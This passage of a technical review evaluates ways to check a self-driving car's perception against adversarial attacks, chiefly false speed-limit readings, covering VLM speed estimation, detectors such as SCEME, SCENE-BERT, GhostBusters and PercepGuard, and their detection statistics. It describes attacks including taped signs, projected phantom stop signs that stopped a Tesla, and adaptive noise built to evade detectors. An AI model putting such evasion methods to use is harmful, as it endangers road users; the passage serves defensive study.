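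Hadzic, Blanton and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem in *RasterNet* by replacing the road facts with laser measurements from aircraft, which capture slopes, bends and nearby buildings. With image and laser data together, 50.5% of estimates were within 5 mph, against 42.0% for their image-only network. If the errors are roughly normal, the 50.5% figure implies an average error of about 6 mph (9 km/h). The model did badly on roads with free-flow speeds below 10 mph and on main roads in cities, where speeds depend on the timing of traffic lights, which isn't visible from above. It also overestimated the speed on a dirt road, a type that was rare in its training data.

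A speed estimate from an aerial image may be no more precise than one from the car's camera. But a carmaker could compute it in advance for every road and store it with the map, so an attacker could not change it by sticking something on a sign.

### Vision-language models on the same task

Vision-language models have so far shown little sign of doing better in tests unless they were given extra training, even though their original training data covers far more roads than five drives around Madrid.

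In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) gave ten openly available models one or more frames from a car's front camera and asked how fast the car should drive in the next few seconds. They scored the answers against the car's recorded speed three seconds later. The lowest average error was 10.6 km/h, compared with 10.7 km/h for always answering 20.7 km/h, the median of the test set. The models had roughly 4 to 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

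Assuming that the car would keep its current speed gave an error of only 4.1 km/h, far lower than that of any of the models. But this rule would be useless as a check. If a false sign had already made the car accelerate from 50 to 90 km/h, the rule would predict 90, so a speed of 90 would pass the check. A low error in forecasting a car's next speed is therefore weak evidence that a model can estimate the right speed.

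Winter and colleagues trained one of the models, Qwen3-VL, on about 20,000 more examples of the task, which cut its error from 10.6 to 6.7 km/h. A linear formula that estimated the speed from the model's internal features had a lower error, at 7.0 km/h before the extra training and 5.2 km/h after it. An auxiliary head would work in much the same way, so anyone building a checker on such a model may get better estimates from its features than from its written answers.

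In a version of the task with three speed classes, shuffling the earlier frames barely affected the trained model's score, so most of the gain didn't depend on their order. This is a weakness in a model that has to plan around moving traffic, but it matters less for a scene check, since houses and lane markings look the same in any order.

The untrained models also relied heavily on the current speed given in the prompt. When that speed was false, their typical score on the three-class task fell to 19%, below the 33% expected from random answers. It would be safer to get an estimate from such a model before telling it the proposed speed.

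Related tests support this. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), models usually detected whether a vehicle was moving, with F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.12 to 0.32 on how fast vehicles were going. These scores are for actual rather than appropriate speed, but the appropriate speed in traffic depends on how fast vehicles are actually going.

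In *GeoJEPA*, Lundqvist and Delvret (2025) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for the highest speed limit in each of 400 aerial images. Its average error was 39.3 km/h, compared with 41.7 for a dummy baseline and 19.2 for an ordinary image network with a small trained output. These errors overstate how far off the speed estimates were, because the correct answer for an image without roads was set to −100. In one published example, a model overlooked a forest road with a limit of 80 and so missed by 180. When the road was easy to see, GPT-4o could come close, for example answering 60 when the correct value was 64.

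### The smallest error a check can catch

These accuracies determine which false readings a check can flag. If a checker estimates the legal limit as accurately as the best Madrid model estimated the appropriate speed in town, and its errors are normally distributed with mean zero, then its mean absolute error of 6.02 km/h corresponds to a standard deviation $\sigma$ of $6.02 \times \sqrt{\pi/2} = 7.5$ km/h. The check raises an alarm when the reading exceeds the estimate by more than a threshold $T$.

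When the reading is correct, the gap between reading and estimate is just the checker's own error. To keep the false alarm rate at $f$, the threshold has to be $z_f$ standard deviations, where $z_f$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $f$. When an attacker raises the reading by $\Delta$, the average gap rises by $\Delta$ too. For the check to catch a share $d$ of such attacks, $\Delta$ must exceed the threshold by a further margin, $z_d\,\sigma$, where $z_d$ is the value that the same variable stays below with probability $d$:

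$$T = z_f\,\sigma, \qquad \Delta_{\min} = (z_f + z_d)\,\sigma$$

For a false alarm rate of 1%, $z_f$ is 2.33 and the threshold is 17.5 km/h. A false 120 on a 50 km/h street produces an average gap of 70 km/h, about seven standard deviations above the threshold, so the check practically always flags it. A false 60 produces an average gap of 10 km/h, which is below the threshold, so the check flags it only when the estimate happens to be well below 50, which is 16% of the time. The check would catch about 63% of false 70s and 95% of false 80s.

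The next table shows how a stricter limit on false alarms makes a check less sensitive to speed increases. Its last three columns give the smallest increase, in km/h, that the check would catch nine times in ten, calculated from the accuracy of the best Madrid models and of the Street View network.

| False alarm rate | Threshold in town | False 60s caught on a 50 km/h street | Smallest error, Madrid town | Smallest error, Madrid motorway | Smallest error, Street View |
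|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 38% | 22 | 28 | 40 |
| 1% | 18 | 16% | 27 | 35 | 49 |
| 0.1% | 23 | 4% | 33 | 43 | 60 |
| One in a million | 36 | 0.03% | 46 | 59 | 83 |

The Street View column is the most relevant to a sign reader, because only that network estimated legal limits. A check with that network's accuracy and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would catch McAfee's 85 mph reading on a 35 mph road more than 99% of the time, but would catch the 45 mph reading from McAfee's laboratory tests only about 3% of the time.

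The lower rows are probably too optimistic, because real models make more large misses than a normal curve allows for. The root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, is 1.25 times the mean absolute error when errors follow a normal curve, and a higher ratio is a sign of more large misses. In the tests by Winter and colleagues, the ratio was 1.32 for Qwen3-VL and 1.85 for Cosmos-Reason1. Engineers would need to test many thousands of separate roads to find a threshold that only one correct reading in 1,000 exceeds, whereas the Madrid study tested on one drive of each kind.

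A checker would need a mean absolute error of about 2.2 km/h to catch a false 60 nine times in ten with a false alarm rate of 1%. That is roughly a third of the lowest error from Madrid. Better networks and more data may narrow the gap, except on roads that look alike but have different limits.

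## Experiments on altered images

The detection rates in the last table were calculated from how accurately a scene predicts speed. To measure such rates directly, researchers alter images with software, run a check on them and count the alarms. The main experiments check object labels, such as "car" or "stop sign", or maps of the street scene. None of them checks a speed, so their results apply only partly to speed limits. Some of the checks share the primary model's internal features, while others use only its final list of labels.

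### Looking for traces of tampering

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues at Bosch tested an auxiliary head that outputs the probability that someone has altered the image. They trained an image classifier in the usual way and froze it. They then made an adversarial copy of every training image and trained the head to tell the copies from the originals.

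On CIFAR10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the classifier labelled 91% of clean images correctly. When an attack cut that figure to below 30%, the head correctly classified more than 80% of images as original or altered, in an even mix of the two. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it classified at least 85% correctly, except in one attack setting where it did no better than chance.

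An accuracy of 85% is poor for use in a car. If the head is wrong equally often about originals and copies, its false alarm rate is 15%, and a driver who passes 40 signs a day would get six false alarms.

The head also learned the traces of particular attacks. In one ImageNet test, it scored 90% on the attack it was trained on but only 61% on a similar attack that limits the change to each pixel instead of the total change to the image. A strip of tape on a sign differs more from both attacks than they differ from each other.

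The detection head does not check whether the classifier's answer suits the surroundings, so it could flag a harmless alteration and pass a reading of 85 mph on a residential street. When Metzen and colleagues let the attacker target both the head and the classifier, the head's accuracy fell close to chance in some settings.

### Comparing a network's outputs with each other

In 2018, Xiao, Deng and colleagues described a check that needs no extra network (*Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*). They cut two random, overlapping patches out of an image, ran the same segmentation network on each, and compared the labels where the patches overlapped. A pixel's label depends partly on the pixels around it, but in an ordinary photograph the two patches still produce mostly the same labels. Adversarial noise designed for the whole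 image tends to lose its effect when a patch leaves some of it out, and the labels then disagree.

The measure of agreement is the mean intersection over union:

$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{n_{ii}}{\sum_j n_{ij} + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of pixels that have label $i$ in one patch and label $j$ in the other, and $n$ is the number of labels that occur. For each label, the fraction is the number of pixels that have that label in both patches divided by the number that have it in at least one. In a published example, an ordinary street scene scored 0.70 and four altered versions scored between 0.05 and 0.09.

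With one pair of patches per image, the ROC-AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. With the average of five pairs, it was 1.00 in every test on Cityscapes street images, even when the attacker also optimised the noise against random patches. Ten patches of 512 by 512 pixels contain about 1.25 times as many pixels as one full Cityscapes image, so the extra computation is modest.

However, these attacks were far cruder than one that produces a false speed limit. They made the network output an entirely different scene, such as a picture of Hello Kitty or a road with no cars on it. A sticker on a sign is small, so any patch of the image that contains the sign will usually contain the whole sticker, and two such patches may well give the same wrong answer.

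Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, compared a network's segmentation of a scene with its depth map, which gives the distance to each point. The network computes both from one set of features. The photograph, the segmentation and the depth map should have edges in the same places. The outline of a parked car, for example, usually separates two colours, two labels and two distances.

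The check extracts the edges from all three and measures how similar each pair is. It raises an alarm if at least two of the similarities are below thresholds that the researchers set on clean images. They also trained the network to make the edges agree more closely on clean images, so that a disagreement would stand out. For one simple attack, this training raised the average detection rate across six attack strengths from 53% to 59% on KITTI, a collection of street images, and from 70% to 75% on Cityscapes.

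The next table gives detection rates, at a 5% false alarm rate, for random noise and for projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats the gradient step many times with small changes. The strength is the typical change to a pixel, evidently on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

| Images and alteration | Strength 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, PGD attack | 6% | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% | 91% |
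| KITTI, random noise | 6% | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Cityscapes, PGD attack | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Cityscapes, random noise | 11% | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the two lowest strengths on KITTI, the check flags altered images about as often as clean ones. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD attacks at strengths up to 4 can do a lot of damage without triggering an alarm. The check flags random noise at least as often as it flags attacks. It detects disturbed outputs, whatever the cause, so a grainy picture taken at night might also set it off. These alarms could still be useful, because a car shouldn't rely on disturbed outputs.

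Adding edge agreement to the attacker's goals hardly changed the detection rates. But all these attacks altered the whole image, and the researchers warn that the check may do worse on local changes. A taped digit is a very local change that leaves the sign's position, distance and outline the same, so the edges would hardly change.

### Two networks for two tasks

A recent successor, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit of the chipmaker Qualcomm, compares the findings of two separate networks. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object, and an instance segmentation network traces each object's outline and labels it. Two findings match if they have the same label and overlap by more than a set amount, such as 50%.

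Let $C_{\text{det}}$ be the share of the detector's objects that have a match, and $C_{\text{seg}}$ the share of the segmentation network's objects that do. The consistency score is their harmonic mean:

$$C = \frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}} + C_{\text{seg}}}$$

If the detector lists ten objects and the segmentation network lists eight, with six matches between them, the two shares are 0.60 (6/10) and 0.75 (6/8), and the score is 0.67. A score below a threshold raises the alarm.

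Chen and colleagues combined six detectors with five segmentation networks and tested all 30 pairs on 1,000 images from the BDD100K driving dataset. They used a strong PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255. Every pair reached a ROC-AUC above 0.85, and most exceeded 0.95.

The best pairs, which scored 0.999, combined networks with similar designs. This is surprising because an attack on one network is more likely to fool a similar one, as happened here. One attack cut its target's accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.18 and that of a similar segmentation network from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two networks detected different numbers of nonexistent objects, with different labels and sizes, so few of their detections matched.

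Two networks can therefore share a weakness without giving the same wrong answer, so a second network is a more useful checker than its shared weaknesses suggest, at least against attacks that cause general confusion. An attacker who wants both networks to read "85" needs a specific wrong answer, and Xiao and colleagues found that their altered images rarely produced the chosen false scene in a second segmentation network, even one of identical design. Altered road signs are harder to defend against, because attackers have designed them on one network and used them to fool a different one in a car.

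Chen and colleagues also tried an attack designed to make the two outputs agree. For one pair, it raised the average score to 0.52, from about 0.1 for attacks on a single network. Clean images averaged 0.91. The check still had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 when the attack put the most weight on agreement.

Whether a score for the whole image can expose one altered sign depends on what else is in view. If both networks list 15 objects and disagree only about the sign, the score is 14/15, or 0.93, which is higher than the average clean image scored for that pair. If only two objects are in view, the same disagreement lowers the score to 0.5. A car that wants to check a sign should therefore compare the two networks' answers for that sign alone. (Chen and colleagues do report that their check caught a physical patch that interfered with the detection of traffic signs.)

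### SCEME and the surroundings of each object

SCEME, which Li and colleagues published in 2020, is the best-known attempt to detect an attack using an object's surroundings. It judges each object separately, and it shares some features with the primary model and adds its own.

The primary model is Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions of the image that might contain an object and then labels each one. SCEME builds a graph with one node for each region and one for the whole scene, and connects all the nodes. Each region's node starts with a vector $r$, the features that the detector has already computed for that region.

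The nodes then exchange information, a step called message passing. For each region, SCEME adds up the features of the other regions, giving more weight to those whose position, size and content make them relevant. A gated recurrent unit, a small network with a memory, merges the resulting vector $v$ into $r$. In its standard form, the unit computes

$$r' = \gamma_u \odot r + (1-\gamma_u) \odot \tanh\left(Wv + U(\gamma_r \odot r)\right)$$

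where $W$ and $U$ are learned matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The unit calculates the two gates, $\gamma_u$ and $\gamma_r$, from $r$ and $v$, and their entries lie between 0 and 1. The update gate $\gamma_u$ sets how much of the old description survives. The reset gate $\gamma_r$ sets how much of it goes into the new content. Another unit does the same with the features of the scene node, and SCEME averages the two results.

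Li and colleagues trained this system to detect objects in clean images, without changing the original detector. During training they randomly deleted some of each region's own features, which forced it to rely more on the surroundings.

The gates show how the surroundings altered the description of a region, so they serve as a record of context. Together with the region's original features, they form its context profile:

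$$x = [r, \gamma_{u1}, \gamma_{u2}, \gamma_{r1}, \gamma_{r2}]$$

The last component is a set of auto-encoders, one for each object class. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. One trained only on car profiles reconstructs those well and other profiles badly. When the detector labels a region "car", SCEME sends the region's profile through the car auto-encoder, measures the reconstruction error, and raises an alarm if the error is above the threshold. If the region is really a stop sign, the error should be large. Training requires no attacked images.

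The researchers tested three kinds of attack. Miscategorisation changes an object's label, hiding makes the detector miss the object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object where there is only background. They ran each attack in two forms, faint noise and simulated stickers. The test images came from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes and an average of 2.3 objects per image, and MS COCO, which has 80 classes and an average of 7.7.

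The table gives the ROC-AUC for SCEME, for a version of SCEME whose auto-encoders use only the region's own features, and for Feature Squeezing, an older method that ignores context. Feature Squeezing runs a classifier on the original image and on a copy with fewer colours and less detail, and treats a large difference between the two outputs as a sign of attack.

| Attack | SCEME, VOC | Region only, VOC | Feature Squeezing, VOC | SCEME, COCO | Region only, COCO | Feature Squeezing, COCO |
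|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscategorisation, noise | 0.938 | 0.866 | 0.724 | 0.959 | 0.901 | 0.681 |
| Hiding, noise | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.620 | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.682 |
| Appearing, noise | 0.869 | 0.828 | 0.597 | 0.886 | 0.810 | 0.578 |
| Miscategorisation, stickers | 0.973 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.699 |
| Hiding, stickers | 0.976 | 0.964 | 0.661 | 0.968 | 0.954 | 0.687 |
| Appearing, stickers | 0.970 | 0.927 | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.540 |

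SCEME's ROC-AUC exceeds 0.95 in nine of the twelve tests and is higher than Feature Squeezing's in all twelve. But most of that advantage remains when the auto-encoders use only the region's own features. Adding the gates raises the ROC-AUC by 0.005 to 0.076. This comparison somewhat understates the value of context, because the detector's features for a region already contain some information about its surroundings.

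The results by number of objects also suggest that neighbouring objects contribute little. For noise that changed an object's label in COCO images, the ROC-AUC was 0.976 when the image contained a single object and 0.891 when it contained four. It depended more clearly on the number of regions that the detector had proposed for the attacked object, rising from 0.896 for one to three regions to 0.988 for nine to twelve. SCEME seems to benefit a lot from having several overlapping views of the same object, and from detecting that an object doesn't look like its label.

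Context helps more at low false alarm rates, which a car needs. In the test on 1,000 altered stop signs, adding the gates raised the detection rate from 33% to 54% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but only from 91% to 93% at a false alarm rate of 10%.

That test is less relevant to speed limits than it appears, because the COCO collection has no class for speed limit signs. Li and colleagues evaluated misclassification into only 12 classes: stop sign, background, and ten common ones that include car, chair, bowl and giraffe. Telling a stop sign from a giraffe is much easier than telling a 35 mph sign from an 85 mph one, which has the same shape and appears in similar places. The researchers also added the stickers to the images with software, which, as they point out, favours the attacker because nothing distorts the pattern on its way to the camera.

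Faster R-CNN proposes hundreds of regions per image. If SCEME checked 300 regions with a false alarm rate of 0.1% for each, and the errors were independent, it would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm per image. A car that checked only the regions around a speed limit sign would avoid most of these false alarms. Later work found that attackers who know about SCEME can evade it.

### Checking only the list of labels

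After SCEME, the same laboratory at the University of California, Riverside, developed a check that shares no features with the primary model. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes this system, SCENE-BERT. It receives only the detector's list of objects, not the image, and treats the list as a sentence.

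Each object becomes a word that combines its label with its position on a three-by-three grid. A picture with an elephant on the right and vehicles below it might become "5-elephant, 7-car, 8-car, 8-truck". With 80 classes and nine cells, the vocabulary for COCO has 720 words. The researchers trained a language model on these sentences by hiding random words and having the model predict them from the rest.

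To check a new image, the system hides each word in turn and looks up the probability that the model gives to the word that was there. The lowest of these probabilities is the score for the whole image:

$$c = \min_i \; q(t_i \mid \text{all the other words})$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th word, and a low $c$ raises an alarm. This is very close to the scene check described earlier. The negative logarithm of $c$ is the surprise score of the least expected object, and hiding the word serves the same purpose as blanking out the sign.

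For most kinds of attack, Yin and colleagues generated 10,000 examples, using noise across the whole image. They also ran SCEME on whole images from the VOC collection and got results close to the original ones. The next table gives the ROC-AUC with Faster R-CNN as the primary model.

| Images and check | Changed label | Hidden object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
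| VOC, SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| VOC, Feature Squeezing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| COCO, SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO, Feature Squeezing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

When the check used only the list of labels and not their positions, its ROC-AUC for changed labels on VOC fell from 0.88 to 0.83, so the list alone is enough to catch many of them. In two published examples, SCENE-BERT caught attacks that SCEME missed. One changed a bird's label to "boat" and the other changed a horse's label to "dining table". SCENE-BERT also worked about equally well with YOLO, a detector of a different design, without retraining.

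Feature Squeezing scored 0.53 here for changed labels on VOC, much lower than its 0.72 in the SCEME experiments. The attacks and scoring methods differed, so the size of any advantage over Feature Squeezing depends heavily on the set-up.

The method detects hidden objects barely better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.55, because COCO images contain many objects and a list with one missing usually still makes sense. A car would face the same difficulty if someone hid a speed limit sign, because a street without a sign in view is ordinary.

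SCENE-BERT also can't detect a plausible substitution, such as a car in place of a bus. Yin and colleagues argue that such errors do less harm, since a self-driving car is unlikely to hit a bus just because it labelled the bus a car. The same holds to some extent for a false 45 mph limit on a 35 mph street.

### From object labels to speed limits

A ROC-AUC for object labels says little about speed limits until one knows how different the true and false answers are. A rough conversion is possible. If a checker's speed errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker raises the reading by $\Delta$, then

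$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For a checker as accurate as the best Madrid model in town, $\sigma$ is 7.5 km/h. Matching SCEME's 0.959 for changed labels on COCO would then take a false limit between 18 and 19 km/h too high. With the accuracy of the Street View network, it would take about 34 km/h.

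For a false reading of 60 on a 50 km/h street, the Madrid model has a ROC-AUC of 0.83, which compares reasonably well with the results for SCENE-BERT. At a false alarm rate of 1%, however, the same check would catch only 16% of these readings. A check can therefore score highly on object labels and still protect poorly against small changes of speed.

VOC and COCO are also collections of everyday photographs, which are far more varied than road scenes. Most objects on a road belong there, so they are less conspicuous than a bowl on a motorway would be. The studies that use street images avoid this problem, but their attacks alter the whole image instead of one sign.

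None of these experiments includes a driving action. They count an attack as caught when an alarm goes off, without testing whether a car could respond in time or what it would do next. They also count an alarm about a mislabelled bird the same as one about a false speed limit. Failing to catch a false limit of 85 mph on a residential street matters much more than failing to catch a false 40 on a 35 mph road, so a useful test would weight each error by its consequences.

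The surroundings can mislead the primary model as well as the checker. *Connecting the Dots* checks the detector's label against the context, but detectors also use context. According to *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), they may report nonexistent objects in scenes where such objects are common, and miss real ones against an unusual background. A checker that has learned the same associations would miss both kinds of error.

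That paper uses the dependence on context to test for backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants during training so that a certain object triggers a wrong output. A detector's confidence in an ordinary object varies with the scene, but its confidence in a trigger object stays high everywhere. An answer that never changes with the surroundings can therefore also be suspicious.

*ContextShift* (2026) offers a way to measure how strongly detectors depend on context. It places objects from COCO photographs on new backgrounds and grades each combination by how often the object and the background occur together, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

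$$\text{NPMI}(o,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(o,b)}{p(o)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(o,b)}$$

Here $p(o)$ and $p(b)$ are the frequencies of the object and the background, and $p(o,b)$ is the frequency of the two together. The value is 1 if they only occur together, 0 if they are unrelated, and close to −1 if they almost never occur together. With a similar scale for speed limits and types of road, researchers could test a scene check separately on typical and unusual roads to find out where its false alarms occur.

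Checks that rely on other objects have particular difficulty with empty scenes. Yin and colleagues left out all images with a single object, because a one-word sentence has no context. On a country road, a speed limit sign may be the only object in view that a detector has a label for. The width of the road, its bends and the absence of houses would still help indicate the limit, but a list of labels leaves these out, so a check on speed also needs the image.

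## Experiments with real signs, projections and moving vehicles

An attacker on a real road has to put something in front of the lens, such as a printed pattern, a screen or a beam of light, because he can't edit the camera's image. It also has to keep working as the distance and lighting change. Researchers have tried several checks on attacks of this kind and have reported detection rates of 96% or more for three of them, GhostBusters, PercepGuard and PhySense. But these checks test whether an object is real or has the right label, not whether a speed suits the road.

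### A Tesla and a fake stop sign

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks with "phantoms", flat pictures of objects shown by a projector or screen. In one test, the researchers placed a 42-inch television on a closed campus road as a stand-in for a digital billboard. It played an ordinary advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in the upper left corner for half a second. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road. The car also stopped when a sign appeared for only 125 milliseconds, which a driver could easily miss.

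In another test, Nassi and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road. A Model X with older hardware, approaching on cruise control at 18 mph, braked to 14 mph even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors can't detect a flat picture. They suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy. Such a policy is easy to defend, because a car that ignored its camera whenever the radar found nothing would sometimes ignore a real pedestrian. But under this policy, a second sensor doesn't protect the car from projected images, because it can't overrule the camera.

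The researchers parked the car two metres from a white screen and projected stop signs for one to 24 frames, at 24 frames per second, to find out how long a phantom must last to be detected. The car detected every sign shown for more than 416 milliseconds and some of the shorter ones. A Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver, also gave false notifications for projected signs and for signs hidden in an advertisement.

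### Four small networks for one sign

The proposed defence, GhostBusters, is separate from the detector and classifies each detected sign as real or phantom. It crops the sign and its surroundings from the image and prepares a different input for each of four small networks.

| Network | Input | What can give a phantom away |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The area around the sign, with the sign itself masked out | A place where no sign would stand, such as the middle of the road |
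| Surface | The sign alone, in colour | Bricks or leaves showing through the picture |
| Light | The brightness of each pixel of the sign | More light than a real sign reflects |
| Depth | How far each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame | A "sign" that moves together with the wall behind it |

GhostBusters uses a fifth network to make the final classification, rather than counting the other networks' votes. The fifth network's input is a single list of the activations from an inner layer of each of the other networks. It can learn, for instance, that odd lighting matters less when the other evidence is normal. The system has about a million parameters and takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card.

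The researchers drove around a city at night, recording real signs with a dashcam, and then drove past phantoms projected on nine surfaces. They used 20,432 of the images for training and 5,108 for testing. They trained the context network on a separate set of 20,658 road images with the centre masked out. The mask covered a sign in some images and an ordinary part of the scene in the others, and the network learned to tell the two apart from the part of the image still visible.

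So the context network estimates whether a sign is likely to stand in a certain place, but not what the sign is likely to show. McAfee's strip of tape would not change the network's input, because the sign is masked. A taped sign on a real post also has normal lighting and depth, so GhostBusters would probably accept it as real. Blanking out the sign for a speed check is the same idea as this masking, but a network that estimates a speed would need a wider view than a crop around the sign.

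### What the 99.4% rests on

Nassi and colleagues report a detection rate of 0.994 at a false alarm rate of zero. They chose the threshold so that every real sign in the test passed, and 99.4% of the phantoms still exceeded it. How tightly this result limits the false alarm rate in general depends on the number of real signs tested. By a common rule, if $n$ independent cases produce no false alarm, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,700. For a driver who passes 40 speed limit signs a day, that would be a false alarm about every six weeks. The actual bound is looser, because some of the images showed phantoms and others probably showed the same sign several times.

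The researchers also measured how well GhostBusters would protect seven existing sign detectors. Between 81.2% and 99.7% of the phantoms fooled the detectors without GhostBusters, which cut the success rate to 0.01%. That figure probably doesn't come from the setting with zero false alarms, where GhostBusters misses 0.6% of phantoms. If the missed phantoms fool the detectors at the same rates as without GhostBusters, about 0.5% to 0.6% of attacks succeed at that setting, which is still very good but roughly fifty times the reported 0.01%.

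All four networks together did better than any smaller combination, so the context network contributes something that the other three don't. But a single ordinary network, trained on the same real and phantom signs, already caught 97.6% of phantoms with no false alarms. Splitting the work among specialized networks added 1.8 percentage points, and the context network accounts for only part of that gain. Projected light at night also differs from real signs in many ways besides context. The split may matter more against an attacker who knows about the defense, since the four networks together held up much better than any one of them when the researchers aimed eight kinds of attack at the networks themselves.

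The attack worked on the Tesla, and the GhostBusters checker recognised such attacks in dashcam pictures. But GhostBusters never ran in the Tesla, so nobody tested whether the car would have kept driving with the checker running.

### Does the object move like its label?

In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues present PercepGuard, which checks an object's label against its movement. It is meant to detect attacks that change the label, for example from "car" to "person". A car on a motorway that mistakes the vehicle ahead for a person might brake hard. But the mislabelled vehicle still moves like a vehicle, and PercepGuard looks for this contradiction.

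An object tracker follows each object from frame to frame and draws a box around it. Four numbers describe the box in frame $i$: the position of its centre, its height and its width, written $b_i = (x_i, y_i, h_i, w_i)$. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of a sequence, reads the boxes one at a time:

$$g_i = R(b_i, g_{i-1})$$

Here $g_i$ is the summary after frame $i$. A final layer turns the summary into a label, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if this label differs from the detector's. PercepGuard doesn't process the pixels, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker used a sticker, a screen or a projector.

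Man and colleagues report that five frames are enough for a reliable label, which they give as 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But the videos they used have only five frames per second, so the five frames spanned about a second. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, so the network might need more than five frames at 30 frames per second.

On real driving videos from BDD100K, PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about the defense. Attackers who did know also distorted the boxes to make a car's track resemble a person's, and they did better with larger patches. They had the best chance when both vehicles moved at the same speed. The car in front then hardly moves in the picture, like a pedestrian seen from a stationary car, so the attacker only has to make its box tall and narrow.

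The vehicle's own speed resolves the ambiguity, because no pedestrian stays just ahead of a car going 30 mph. The researchers added this speed and the object's speed relative to the car to the network's inputs for each frame. They tested this version in a simulator because the real videos lacked the necessary measurements. The table shows how many aware attacks each version detected.

| Data and input | Patch size in pixels | What the attacker can alter | Detection rate |
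|---|---|---|---|
| Real videos, boxes only | 20 × 20 | Camera image | 98.7% |
| Real videos, boxes only | 40 × 40 | Camera image | 90.3% |
| Real videos, boxes only | 60 × 60 | Camera image | 85.7% |
| Simulation, boxes and speeds | 60 × 60 | Camera image | 99.4% |
| Simulation, boxes and speeds | 60 × 60 | Camera image and lidar | 97.9% |
| Simulation, boxes and speeds | 60 × 60 | Camera image and speed sensor | 85.3% |
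| Simulation, boxes and speeds | 60 × 60 | All three | 72.7% |

Man and colleagues attribute the rise from 86% to 99% to the added speeds. But the two figures also come from different data, with five kinds of object in the real videos and three in the simulation, so part of the rise may have another cause. Comparing the simulated attacks with each other gives better evidence. Detection fell by 14 percentage points when the attacker could also falsify the car's own speed, but falsifying the lidar's relative speed lowered it by less than two. Relative speed adds little because it can also be inferred from how fast the box grows or shrinks.

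The 99% and the 5% false alarm rate in the paper's summary also come from different experiments. The 5% is from the real videos, where attackers who knew about the check had up to a 14% chance of evading it. In the simulation, the false alarm rate was about 8%, with or without the speeds. At either rate, nearly every alarm would be false if attacks are as rare as they seem to be.

### A screen on the back of a truck

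For the physical test, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a second vehicle with a dashcam. They also shone a small projector at the truck from the dashboard of the following vehicle. They recorded 45 videos in a parking garage and on a campus street. People drove both vehicles, and the detector and PercepGuard processed the recordings afterwards, so the alarms could not affect the driving.

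Many of the attacks failed even with no defence in place. Pictures of people on the screen fooled the detector in 63% of cases, pictures of stop signs in 40%, and the computed patches in about half. The projector did worse, partly because the driver couldn't refocus it whenever the distance changed. The street tests had to take place at night because daylight washed out the images from both devices. The researchers estimate that a projector strong enough to evade PercepGuard would cost about $13,000 for use at night and $375,000 for use by day.

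PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 85% to 99%. It missed two pictures of people, both shown while the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. It caught every stop sign because the signs appeared to move along the road, which real stop signs don't do.

These drives measured detection but not false alarms, and they used a version of PercepGuard trained on simulated driving. In a separate test, a network trained in the simulator wrongly flagged 17% of objects in the real videos. That network didn't use speeds, so the version on the road may have done better, but 5% is probably too low an estimate of its false alarm rate.

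Man and colleagues also compared PercepGuard with SCEME, which judges each object by its surroundings in a single frame. PercepGuard reached a detection rate of 98% at a false alarm rate of 5%, a better trade-off than SCEME's. A single frame may not show whether a "person" in the middle of the picture is someone crossing in front of a waiting car or a mislabelled vehicle in moving traffic.

PercepGuard wouldn't catch an altered speed limit, though, because a 35 mph sign that reads as 85 still stands beside the road and moves out of view like any other sign.

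### Reasoning over a graph of the scene

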